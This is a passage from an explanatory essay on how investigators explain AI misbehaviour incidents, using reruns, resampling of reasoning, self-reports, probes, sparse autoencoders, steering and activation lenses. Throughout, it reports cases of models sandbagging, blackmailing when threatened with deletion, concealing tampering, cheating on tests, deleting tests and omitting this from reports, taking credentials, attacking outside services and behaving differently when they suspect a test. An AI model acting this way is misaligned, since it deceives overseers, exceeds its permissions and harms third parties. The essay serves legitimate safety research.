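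The essay advises building test situations in which the model has a legitimate way to finish its task, the user's wishes are clear, and nothing in the prompt pushes the model toward the bad action. Following this advice would have prevented some of the early confusion, since the user's wishes were unclear in the shutdown test and the prompt pushed the model toward the bad action in the blackmail test. Real incidents aren't guaranteed to meet these conditions, however, and investigators may have to judge a model that acted on a contradictory prompt during a real job.

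### When confusion becomes an excuse

Investigators can also accept confusion as an explanation too easily. The arithmetic test's results led to a public dispute over this in the comments. After their added sentence largely failed, the researchers made the user's wishes clearer. In one version, they removed an opening line about deciding whether to deploy the model, marked the warning as a comment for developers, and lengthened the documentation around it. In another, they moved the warning into a log of past edits, which showed that the developers had not meant the model to see it. Combining such changes cut R1's sandbagging from 60.5% to 4.2%. When the researchers tried their changes on OpenAI's o3, its rate fell from 31.6% to zero. They wrote that ambiguous instructions fully explained both models' behaviour.

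A researcher who had worked on an earlier study of o3 disagreed. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* had found that o3's sandbagging was at least partly an attempt to avoid consequences for its deployment or abilities. He argued that for almost any bad behaviour, somebody can find a combination of changes that makes it disappear and then call the model confused. If a model sandbagged in real use, such an experiment would not reassure him. He also thought that developers already tend to favour confusion as an explanation, and that models are good at persuading themselves that the user wanted whatever they did.

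The other side replied that they had designed the changes on R1 and then applied them to o3 once, rather than searching for a change that happened to work. The changes were meant to remove confusion and never told the model not to sandbag. They also objected to the earlier study's finding that o3 sandbagged only when a high score threatened its deployment or abilities. A warning about deployment, they argued, is also the only kind that clashes with a prompt about deciding whether to deploy the model, so the clash might have confused o3.

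The critic then gave results for prompts without the deployment line, each run 200 times. Under many of these prompts, o3 still sandbagged when a high score would lead to unlearning or a decision not to deploy it. It did not sandbag to a significant degree under any of the control consequences. His opponents agreed that this answered their objection. They had already withdrawn the claim that confusion fully explained o3's behaviour, but they stood by their conclusion about R1.

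The critic has the better case on o3, because an experiment that removes a behaviour shows only that the behaviour depended on something the experiment changed. Suppose o3 sandbags only when it wants to avoid unlearning and can also tell itself that the user would approve. Either clarifying the instructions or replacing unlearning with a harmless consequence would then stop the sandbagging. A team that tested only one of these changes would think it had found the whole cause. To find out whether both factors matter, investigators have to test the two in combination, as in the table for the funding email.

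The worry about searching for a convenient change is also easy to quantify. Suppose each change that investigators try has a 10% chance of stopping the behaviour for some irrelevant reason. If they try 20 changes, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%.$$

Reporting only the change that stopped the behaviour would make almost any model look confused. An investigator who wants to find malice could make the opposite error by reporting only the changes that failed to stop it. Investigators can guard against both errors by writing down their predictions beforehand and reporting every change they tried. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a study of reward hacking, put its hypotheses into a protocol before collecting the data for its first experiment, and disclosed that it had added one comparison after a small pilot.

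During a recent misconfigured test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI while repeatedly stating in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic found clear evidence in the environment that the model was on the real internet, and judged that its actions were consistent with knowing this. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make the reality plainer and reran the model, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions. The rerun therefore did not support the innocent explanation that the model acted as it did because it thought the situation was simulated.

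This counts against simple confusion, since a model that attacks only because it thinks nothing is real should become more careful as it starts to doubt that. The edit may have been incomplete, like the extra sentence in R1's arithmetic test, and the model may still have thought a simulation more likely. But a model that goes ahead despite a serious chance that the situation is real is at least reckless, like a person who fires a weapon that may well be loaded. Anthropic described this behaviour as the most concerning misalignment among the incidents it reviewed, and published the transcript so that others could check its analysis.

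### What a rerun needs

These experiments are possible only if investigators can recreate the incident. They need the same model version, system prompt, scaffolding and settings, along with the full transcript and a snapshot of the files as they stood when the agent acted. If the engineer has only the final state of the folder, the script is already gone and the agent has nothing to delete. A company that wants to be able to run these experiments has to save snapshots while its agents work, before it knows which runs it will need to investigate.

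Outside services are harder to restore. A website may have changed since the incident, and nobody should let an agent attack a real company again as a test. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* suggests having a language model invent the services' replies. Another approach is to intercept real web pages and alter them before the agent sees them. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for behavioural tests of AI systems, describes a tool that does this for an online shop, changing prices, ratings and other details one at a time to see which sway an agent. Interception works best for services that an agent can safely visit.

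A model may notice that it is in a replica. AISI took real coding tasks from its own staff, summarised them and ran them again in its simulated company. The Claude models could not reliably tell these reruns from the original sessions, which suggests that a good replica can go unnoticed. When asked, however, they could still tell AISI's safety tests from real work, because the tasks themselves looked like tests. A replay of an incident is likely to have the same problem, since incidents often involve the kind of temptation used in safety tests. If a model behaves well in the replay, investigators can't be sure whether their change stopped the bad behaviour or the model recognised the set-up. Before changing anything, they should rerun the incident and confirm that the bad behaviour appears at roughly its original rate.

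METR could not take even that step for the Hugging Face attack because it could not query the internal research model. It had to infer the agents' motives from what they wrote and from patterns across many transcripts. Even with access to the model, a full replay would be difficult because an agent on the message board was responding to hundreds of others. Investigators could play back the recorded messages only until the agent did something it had not done in the original run. After that, they would have to simulate or rerun the other agents too.

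A smaller experiment would avoid most of this. Investigators could repeatedly restart one agent just before its first action against Hugging Face, add a sentence saying that the company is real and not part of the test, and count how often the agent goes ahead. They would then repeat this with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, to check that the interruption alone did not change the agent's behaviour. If OpenAI has kept the model's weights, it could run the experiment itself or let METR do so.

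## How far can the model's stated reasoning be trusted?

METR could not rerun the internal research model, so its account of why agents attacked Hugging Face depends largely on what the agents wrote at the time. Investigators are often in this position and have to decide how far to trust such text.

Investigators can draw on three accounts of a model's action: the reasons it wrote in its chain of thought before acting, the explanation it gives when asked afterwards, and the judgement of a fresh copy of the model that is given the transcript. In the case of the deleted script, the agent might have written that the script slowed everything down and later explained that the script had looked unused, while a fresh copy might have called the deletion sabotage.

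Only reasoning written before an action can have influenced it, because a model reads its own earlier text as it writes. When the model explains the action later, it may be working from the transcript alone, as an outside reader would.

### Reasons left out

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reports the considerations that led to the answer or action. It can be unfaithful by leaving out something that influenced the model, or by giving a reason that made no difference.

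In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used misleading hints to study what a model's stated reasoning omits. They asked a small model related to DeepSeek R1 each multiple-choice question 100 times with a note that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer, and 100 times without it. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of that answer by at least ten percentage points. For each one, they picked a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

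They then copied the start of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint and had the model finish it 100 times. They repeated the test, adding one more sentence of the reasoning each time. The more of the reasoning they copied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence causing it. The hint seems to have biased many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen the hint.

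An investigator reading one of these transcripts would probably find nothing obviously wrong with it. But the researchers chose questions on which the hint influenced the answer and reasoning that did not mention it, so the experiment shows how an unmentioned influence operates but gives little evidence of how common such influences are.

The same researchers had another model, Qwen3-8B, decide whether to interview job candidates. The résumés were identical except for names that suggested a different sex or ethnicity. Models almost never mention either in their reasoning. For each version, the researchers generated 500 chains of thought and grouped similar sentences. Some arguments reliably moved the decision, such as calling the candidate overqualified, which pushed the model towards rejection. How often the model raised an argument depended partly on the name. Each argument could therefore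 be a real reason for the decision, even though the text didn't explain why the model raised it for one candidate and not another. An investigator could find that out only by comparing many transcripts.

### Testing a sentence by resampling

To find out whether a stated reason mattered, investigators can use resampling:

1. Choose a sentence in the transcript and cut the text just before it.
2. Have the model continue from the cut many times, and discard any continuation that starts by saying much the same thing.
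3. Have the model continue equally often from just after the original sentence.
4. Compare how often the action follows.

The difference between the two rates is the sentence's effect, just as it would be for a message on the agents' board.

Suppose the coding agent wrote "nobody will miss this script". If it deletes the script in 70 of 100 runs with that sentence and 66 of 100 without it, the sentence explains little, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

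The model may also return to the same idea a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore cut the text again wherever the idea came back and regenerated it from there, repeating this until the idea no longer appeared. They define an idea's resilience as the number of rounds this takes. This let them study runs in which the idea never appeared.

They applied this to four openly available models in the blackmail test, in which a model faces deletion. For each model, they took 20 chains of thought that had ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", were the easiest to remove, usually disappearing for good after one to four rounds.

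Removing them barely changed what the models did. The researchers sorted responses into six kinds, from acceptance to explicit blackmail, and measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D = \sum_k P_k \ln \frac{P_k}{Q_k},$$

where $Q_k$ is the share of responses of kind $k$ with the sentence and $P_k$ the share without the idea. The result is zero if nothing changes. Self-preservation sentences scored about 0.001 to 0.003. For scale, if there were only two outcomes and the model blackmailed in half of the runs, a score of 0.003 would mean a change of about four percentage points. Sentences that planned the blackmail mattered more.

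Macar and colleagues suggest that the self-preservation sentences are mostly rationalisations. That seems right, but self-preservation could still be a motive. The threat of deletion was in the prompt on every run, and their own experiment with hints shows that a prompt can steer a model without appearing in its reasoning. To test the motive, investigators would have to remove the threat of deletion, which is an environment intervention. The planning sentences unsurprisingly have a larger effect, because a model that has drafted a blackmail threat is already close to sending it. They show the steps that led to blackmail but don't explain the model's motive.

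Resampling can also show how early in its reasoning a model becomes likely to take an action. Aditya and Gerson, who ran the number-guessing test in which Kimi K2 Thinking often opened the file with the answer, found that the model tended to mention cheating only near the end of a very long first stretch of reasoning (at the median, 88% of the way through). Yet the opening paragraph already made a large difference. Kimi cheated in 96 of 147 runs with one opening and in 63 of 167 with another. Openings about the rules and the grading tended to lead to more cheating than openings that went straight to the puzzle.

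The effect was even larger for Kimi K2.5, which normally cheated in only 6 of 99 runs. When the researchers restarted it from the first paragraph of one of those six, it cheated in 25 of 29. In that paragraph, the model only restates the puzzle and its rules, without mentioning cheating. An investigator who looked for the sentence where the model decided to cheat would have overlooked this paragraph, after which cheating was already likely.

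Investigators who test a model's reasoning by changing it should have the model write the replacement text. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concern. Sentences the researchers wrote themselves or took from other transcripts had little effect on average. When they instead had the model generate many continuations at the same point and picked ones that expressed doubt, some of these eliminated blackmail altogether. Models often ignored or quickly overrode inserted text that did not fit, so the idea in a handwritten sentence may matter even if inserting the sentence changes nothing.

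### DeepSeek R1 and its earlier copy

Resampling produced a different result for DeepSeek R1, which concealed tampering with a maths test in 46.9% of runs when an earlier copy of itself was responsible and in 7.4% when an employee was. To test whether R1 was trying to be consistent with that copy, Aditya and Gerson resampled its reasoning whenever it mentioned the copy's identity, and concealment fell to 33.0% of runs.

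These sentences therefore influenced R1, unlike the self-preservation sentences in the blackmail test. But removing them lowered concealment by only 13.9 points, while changing the source of the tampering lowered it by 39.5 points. The written reasoning accounts for about a third of the larger effect. The rest may come from influences that R1 never wrote down, relevant sentences that the filter missed, or other differences between the two situations.

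Aditya and Gerson also scored individual sentences in one run where R1 concealed the tampering and one where it was honest, comparing 50 continuations from before each sentence with 50 from after it. In the first run, the highest-scoring sentence was "However, the previous instance already did the tampering", which raised concealment by about 21 points. In the honest run, a sentence about the earlier copy having answered "no" to avoid detection raised concealment by 17.5 points. These scores are weak evidence on their own. With 50 continuations on each side, chance can produce differences of up to about 20 points, and the highest of many noisy scores is probably too high.

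The details of the motive are also unclear. Concealment fell considerably when the researchers removed the note's last line, "I hope you understand why I did this", so R1 may have been responding partly to a direct appeal. They also couldn't tell whether any mention of the earlier copy encouraged concealment, or only the thought that the two copies had the same values.

### Explanations on request

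After runs in which Kimi K2 Thinking cheated at the number-guessing test, Aditya and Gerson asked it whether reading the answer file was legitimate. It said yes about 80% of the time. When they asked about the same behaviour in the third person, it never said yes. An investigator who asked only the first question would probably conclude that Kimi had misunderstood the rules, and one who asked only the second might conclude that it had knowingly broken them. The answers show that Kimi can recognise this kind of cheating and also excuse its own, but they don't establish what it believed when it opened the file.

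A model's stated reasons can also depend on how the question is asked. When Kimi K2.5 had to justify its edits to the funding email as it made them, it cited protecting investors in every case where it disclosed the surveillance, legal compliance in 97% and ethical concerns in 84%. Yet of the single changes researchers made to the documents, removing the ethical content had the largest effect. When they asked Kimi to rank its motives, it put human rights first most often, which fits that result better. Investigators should therefore ask the model to choose between reasons, since it may otherwise endorse every respectable one.

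When asked to choose whether it had wanted to protect the investors or use them to hold the company to account, Kimi chose protection in all 70 cases. This matches the results of the experiments in which the researchers changed the email's recipient, but a unanimous answer to a forced-choice question could also reflect the question's wording. Aditya and Gerson treat the answer only as supporting evidence.

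A fresh copy of a model can predict better behaviour than the model actually shows. When researchers showed Kimi K2.5 the start of a run and asked what it would do, it predicted it would disclose the surveillance in 78% of cases, but it did so in 65% in the actual task. A copy may also share the original's blind spots, so its approval would be poor evidence that an action was innocent.

Models do better at describing their general character. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure computer code. Such training can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations. They then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage they measured how harmful the models' responses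 were and asked the models to rate their own harmfulness, without showing them examples of their behaviour. Across 15 models, the rank correlation between measured and self-rated harmfulness was 0.79.

However, the self-ratings missed much of the harm that remained after retraining. On a scale from 0 to 1, the retrained trivia models scored 0.43 for harmfulness on average, compared with about 0.07 for the original models, but they rated themselves at 0.14. A developer relying on self-reports could have declared the problem nearly fixed. Even an accurate self-rating would not explain a particular action, such as why a model deleted a script.

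### What the Hugging Face agents wrote

According to METR, agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer for their hacking test worked. To study their motives, METR had AI analysts read the transcripts of the 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, about 08:00 to 09:00 on July 11. Each agent could have several motives.

| Motive that the analysts identified | Agents out of 100 |
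|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or transcripts from a private dataset | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent was meant to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the agents must have had both of the top two motives ($97 + 89 - 100$), so these counts don't show which one mattered more. The analysts judged that the main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60% of agents and finding solutions or transcripts for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these labels in detail, and it thinks the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Many agents had no clear idea of how the attack would help and were looking for anything useful.

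The evidence that agents knew they were exceeding their task is stronger. In scans of 10 to 30 transcripts, agents often described what they were doing as unintended, and METR saw none that concluded the attack was part of the task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. At least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and decided not to take part.

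Once an agent has written such a sentence, the information is in its context when it takes the next step, whether or not it affects what the agent does. Investigators can therefore use the text as evidence of what the agent knew, even if they doubt that it explains why the agent acted. "Mistake" is a poor description of what these agents did. However, the scans were too small to show how many of the roughly 700 attackers wrote anything similar.

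There are also reasons to think the agents' reasoning was fairly candid. They put great effort into faking commands and results for the scorer, but METR's search found no agent that planned to deceive anyone through its chain of thought. One agent wondered whether anybody logged its thoughts. Training models on their chains of thought could teach them to write reasoning that merely looks good, and METR notes that OpenAI tries to avoid this.

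Even candid reasoning can leave out an influence. Most agents on the board joined the attack within hours, yet the analysts listed helping other agents as a motive for only 21 of the 100 and an assignment as a motive for 25. If OpenAI's training in collaboration left the agents with a habit of joining whatever the group was doing, that habit could have led them to join while they wrote about the scorer.

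The agents' actions offer some independent support for METR's explanation. Soon after the board started, agents worked out how to produce the secret text that proved completion of any task in the test. Agents that wanted only that text had little reason to attack another company. The agents kept working because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a result they had not earned. Some also risked failing their own tasks to learn more about the scorer. The board's main coordinator apparently lost interest in Hugging Face after finding no link to the test's infrastructure, although its transcript ends soon afterwards.

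METR's explanation is probably right for many of the agents, but it rests mainly on reasoning text that AI analysts read and people mostly didn't check. Having people label a random sample of the transcripts, without seeing the AI's labels, would be an inexpensive improvement. The sample should include agents that started the attack and agents that stayed out of it, because those that joined in the busiest hour may have been unusually inclined to follow the others.

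Resampling could test the motive more directly. Investigators could restart GPT-5.6 Sol agents shortly before they joined the attack on Hugging Face, remove every sentence about the scorer, and see whether they still joined. They could then do the same with sentences about other agents. In a separate rerun, they could tell the agents truthfully that the scorer does not read transcripts. Agents that joined to fool the scorer should then lose interest in the attack, whereas agents that were following the group should still join.

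The internal research model may not be permanently out of reach either. OpenAI told METR that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" access to the model after the incident. OpenAI would have no reason to encrypt a deleted model, so the weights probably still exist.

### Why a yes-or-no monitor is not enough

These methods all start from reasoning that people can read, which may become harder to get. OpenAI has said that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is less monitorable than before. Monitorability is how well a monitor, usually another AI model, can predict things about an agent's behaviour, such as whether it is cheating.

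Monitors that can answer yes-or-no questions may be enough to catch bad behaviour, and some researchers think oversight is safe as long as they can still do so. But even a monitor that answered every question correctly would help explain the behaviour only if investigators asked the right ones. Few people would have thought to ask whether R1 was aiming to be consistent with an earlier copy of itself, or whether Claude Opus 4.5 had invented search results because it treated the real ones as an attack.

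If models stop producing readable reasoning, investigators will need another source of hypotheses. They could vary the situation in many ways and look for patterns in what the model does, or study its internal activity. Both are likely to be slower than reading a page of the model's reasoning.

Outside researchers already work with much less text than the developer has. METR could read the agents' full reasoning, but OpenAI allowed it to publish only thirty raw excerpts. METR paraphrased others and marked places where it was unsure what the agent had meant. An outside researcher who suspects a motive that METR did not consider can look for it only in those excerpts and paraphrases.

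## What can the model's internal activity show?

Investigators who have a model's weights can examine the calculations it made while it acted, as well as what it wrote. Researchers call this field interpretability. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has lately put significant effort into explaining incidents, since the explanation often depends on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The need for this work may grow, because Claude Mythos 5.2, a recent Anthropic model, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

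### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, and revises the list over many layers. The last layer turns the list into a prediction of the next token. The model's weights are the same on every run, but the activations depend on the text the model is reading.

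The only random step is when the software picks the next token from the model's predictions. Investigators who feed the exact transcript back into the same weights will therefore get almost the same activations, even months later. If the transcript has gaps or false entries, they will get activations that the model did not have in the original run.

The engineer investigating the deleted script could use this to ask whether the agent represented the script as a security tool when it wrote the command to delete it. A linear probe tests for one such concept. The engineer collects texts in which a file is a security tool and closely matched texts in which it is leftover test code, and records the activation vector $h$ at one layer for each. A standard fitting procedure then finds a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that make

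$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

close to 1 for the first group and close to 0 for the second. The term $w \cdot h$ means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. If $w \cdot h + b$ comes to 1.5 just before the deletion, $p$ is about 0.82, and the agent's activations look more like those for a security tool.

A probe may respond to something other than what it was meant to detect. If its training texts about security tools were also more formal, it may have learned to detect formality. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of probes misfiring. One team prepared five models, two of which did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and another team had to find those two. The second team's probes for deception correctly flagged one of them, but also raised false alarms about honest models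 that the first team had given odd habits, such as using double negatives.

The searching team classified only one of the five models correctly, and two once it could also retrain them. Taylor and colleagues attribute this mainly to how the team read transcripts and prompted the models, and they consider probes more promising. But the team had trouble trusting its probe results because they were hard to calibrate and check.

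False alarms matter most when investigators scan everything an agent did. Suppose a probe flags 90% of deceptive steps and 1% of honest ones, and one step in 1,000 is deceptive. Over 100,000 steps it will flag 90 deceptive steps and 999 honest ones, so only about 8% of the alarms will be right. An alarm is more likely to be right if the investigator already knows that the flagged step caused the harm, because that step is much more likely to be deceptive than one picked at random.

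### Features and steering

A probe can only find a concept that somebody thought to look for. Researchers use a sparse autoencoder to get a list of candidates instead. This is a second, simpler network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a very large stock of directions, using only a few at a time:

$$h \approx c + \sum_i f_i\, d_i.$$

Here $c$ is a constant vector, $d_i$ is a fixed direction and $f_i$ is how strongly that direction is active. Nearly all the $f_i$ are zero. Researchers call each direction a feature. To label one, they read the texts in which it is most active and judge what those texts have in common, often with an AI model's help. After an incident, investigators can list the features that were active just before the action, including some they would not have thought to test for.

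A feature's label is an interpretation, and it may be wrong or too narrow. Even a good label doesn't show why the feature is active. A "theft" feature might respond to a plan to steal, a news story about a burglary or a scene in a novel. Claude Mythos Preview's system card (the safety report Anthropic publishes with a model) describes a scan of the model's training runs for worrying features. Anthropic had to discard groups of transcripts in which the model was just reading about the concept or writing fiction.

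One of the cases it kept is still open to interpretation. The model had to make a code change that involved deleting files, but a bug had left it without the deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. As it considered doing this, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. Anthropic worried that training on such episodes could teach the model to ignore restrictions it represents as moral. But the task required removing the files, and a reader who saw only the label would imagine something much worse.

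To find out whether a concept influences an action, investigators can change the activations while the model is running. This is called steering. They add a multiple of some direction $v$ to the activation vector:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

The direction can be a feature, or the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of prompts. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it. Investigators can restart the agent just before it deleted the script, with and without steering, and compare how often it deletes the script again. Steering too strongly in any direction makes a model incoherent, so researchers limit $\alpha$. They may also steer with directions unrelated to the concept, to check that the effect does not come from disturbing the model in general.

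### A persona behind bad advice

Some of the best evidence that these methods can explain unexpected behaviour comes from OpenAI's research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on insecure code makes it harmful in unrelated conversations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

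The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. Using questions that tended to bring out the bad behaviour, they compared each feature's average activity before and after the extra training. They then steered the model with each of the 1,000 most promising features and kept the ten that controlled the misbehaviour most strongly. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Most of the others related to sarcasm, satire or fiction.

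Adding the toxic persona feature to the ordinary GPT-4o made it give malicious answers, and subtracting the feature from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Together, these results are much stronger evidence that the feature caused the misaligned models' behaviour than the first result alone, which shows only that the feature can cause misbehaviour.

Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o had learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Bad advice is more likely to come from an unpleasant character, so training on bad advice strengthens that character and its other habits. Models' written chains of thought gave some support to this. After OpenAI rewarded a version of its o3-mini model for writing insecure code, the model's reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona.

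The persona is probably a large part of the cause, but not all of it. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal suggestions but not factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. No single feature reproduced any misaligned model's full pattern of behaviour.

The feature could also give an early warning. It became clearly more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the models still scored zero on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the examples were bad for health advice, and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to reward hack. That model scored zero on the same test but was more prone to deceive and to sabotage oversight.

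Wang and colleagues say that this was a fairly easy case. They already knew what the bad behaviour was and could reproduce it at will, and the models had changed only through a short period of narrow training. An investigation after an incident may have none of these advantages.

### What was active when Claude Mythos Preview broke rules

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview applies the same methods to unintended behaviour. Most of this behaviour comes from early versions of the model, and Anthropic believes the worst of it is much rarer in the final version. The company also used an activation verbalizer, a model that learns to describe activations in ordinary language. Its descriptions are easier to read than a list of features, but they can contain invented details, so Anthropic trusts them only when the same idea keeps coming up.

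In one case, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model reported that it lacked the credentials to sign. When the user replied, "But you did it before!", it searched the computer for credentials and then tried to take them from a running program. Features for data leaks and unsafe code were active as it did so, and the verbalizer's descriptions included "risky". Anthropic concludes that the model represented its actions as possibly unsafe, but found no clear evidence that it knew they were wrong. A model could represent an action as a security risk whether or not it also represented the action as forbidden, so these findings don't establish whether the behaviour was a mistake or misalignment.

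Surprisingly, steering the "unsafe and risky code" feature in either direction stopped the model from searching for credentials. When Anthropic weakened the feature, the model attempted the task by ordinary means. When Anthropic strengthened it, the model called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate steering increased the bad behaviour and stronger steering led to refusal. Anthropic interprets such features as representing both the action and a negative judgement of it. Investigators who tried only one strength in one direction could easily draw the wrong conclusion about what a feature does.

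Another investigation covered destructive actions that users had not authorised, such as overwriting a colleague's work. Anthropic cut real transcripts just before the action and reran them with steering. Directions for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model reason less before acting and made destruction more likely. Directions for frustration, paranoia and caution had the opposite effects. In runs without steering, the positive emotions were also more active before destructive actions than before harmless ones. So the model seems to have done damage when little prompted it to stop and think, which resembles carelessness more than hostility.

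The most useful case for judging intent began with an apparent accident. Anthropic had told the model not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing another problem, the model wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. It submitted that answer without saying where it came from, and widened its stated margin of error so that the result would not look suspicious.

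The model's written reasoning already revealed the cover-up, but the features helped show when the mistake became misconduct. None of the worrying features was active when the model wrote the search. Features for cheating and for having privileged information became active once the answer appeared. A missing feature is normally weak evidence of innocence, because the autoencoder may not have learned the relevant concept. Here it had clearly learned some of the relevant concepts, since their features became active moments later. Anthropic reports no steering test for this case, so it is unclear whether those features influenced the cover-up.

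Another case resembles the deleted script. The model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file, arguing that removing a file is different from modifying one, and did not mention the deletion in its final report. The model never wrote about being graded, but the verbalizer's descriptions of about 10% of the tokens mentioned grading, including worry about a penalty for deleting tests. The autoencoder showed a feature for knowingly breaking rules but none for graders. Anthropic suspects that its autoencoder was too small to learn one. Anthropic did not test whether the unspoken thoughts about grading affected what the model did.

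In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that this later model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware that these actions were transgressive while taking them. If so, they should not be called mistakes. But the strength of that conclusion depends on what the features mean, and the case of the missing credentials shows that recognising an action as risky can be very different from recognising that it is not allowed.

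### Does the model think it is in a test?

Investigators who rerun an incident need to know whether the model has recognised that it is in a replica. Anthropic looked for signs of this in simulated conversations with Mythos Preview, excluding those that openly mentioned testing. Signs appeared in 7.6% of the model's turns, mostly in the activations alone, and another 9.4% of turns were ambiguous. In ordinary coding work inside the company, only seven of about 2,700 turns showed such signs. A simple probe for the same concept was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer.

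Anthropic then weakened the directions linked to test awareness in an early version of Mythos Preview. Misbehaviour rose moderately, mainly because the model helped users with harmful requests more often, and deception increased only slightly. The model still misbehaved less often than an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, did without steering. Most of Mythos Preview's good behaviour therefore doesn't seem to have depended on suspecting a test.

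Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weak sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 and its sister model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, so the drop may be partly a real improvement and partly caution under observation. Repeating the scenarios with the models' test awareness weakened would help separate the two.

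### Reading silent reasoning

Verbalizers and autoencoders both require a lot of extra training. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from Anthropic, describes a more direct way to read what a model is thinking but not writing. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that only a small part of the brain's activity is available for speech and deliberate reasoning. The paper argues that language models have a similarly small set of representations that they can put into words and reason with. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (July 6, 2026) introduces the work to general readers.

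The method, called the Jacobian lens, starts by measuring how a small change in the activation vector at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ would change the final layer, at that token or a later one $t'$. It averages this over many positions and 1,000 varied prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right].$$

The average filters out what is peculiar to one prompt and leaves what an activation generally disposes the model to say. Multiplying an activation vector by $J_\ell$ therefore gives a rough forecast of its effect on the final layer, which researchers can convert into words with the model's own output weights $W_U$:

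$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

The norm step rescales the vector, and the softmax turns the scores into a ranking of all the tokens in the model's vocabulary. The top-ranked tokens often appear in neither the prompt nor the answer.

The lens gives independent support for Anthropic's explanation of why Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results. When researchers applied it to the planted material, the top words included "fake", "injection" and "fraud", so the model did class the material as an attack. In another case, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug it had been asked to look for, and decided to plant one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the readout at the comma where the model changed course, and "fake" appeared at the word "add", before the text contained any word related to deception. An investigator could use such readouts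 to find where in a long transcript a model made a decision.

The paper also reports a causal experiment using the blackmail test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it wrote that the situation was a test. The researchers then removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments, such as "fictional" and "simulation", from the model's activations. After this change, it mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (about 7%). The 95% interval for that rate would be roughly 4% to 12% if the runs were independent, but all the runs came from just six prompts.

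The result shows that a model's good behaviour in a replica can depend partly on recognising that it is a replica, but that most of this model's restraint had other causes, since it still refused to blackmail in 93% of runs and often gave ethical reasons. However, removing a model's concept of fiction may damage its judgement in other ways. To rule this out, researchers would have to remove the same number of unrelated directions and check whether blackmail stays at zero.

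Tests on models with implanted flaws were encouraging too. One model had learned to exploit biases in the program that scored it, and to hide this. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its readouts even when the user asked for 17 times 23, but never in those of a normal model. An older form of lens found neither word. In a second model, which had learned to reward hack, words such as "secretly" and "trick" appeared on ordinary coding requests. But these words had already appeared when the model had only been trained on documents describing reward hacks, before it was rewarded for hacking. They may partly reflect what a model has read about, so investigators should not treat them as proof of reward hacking.

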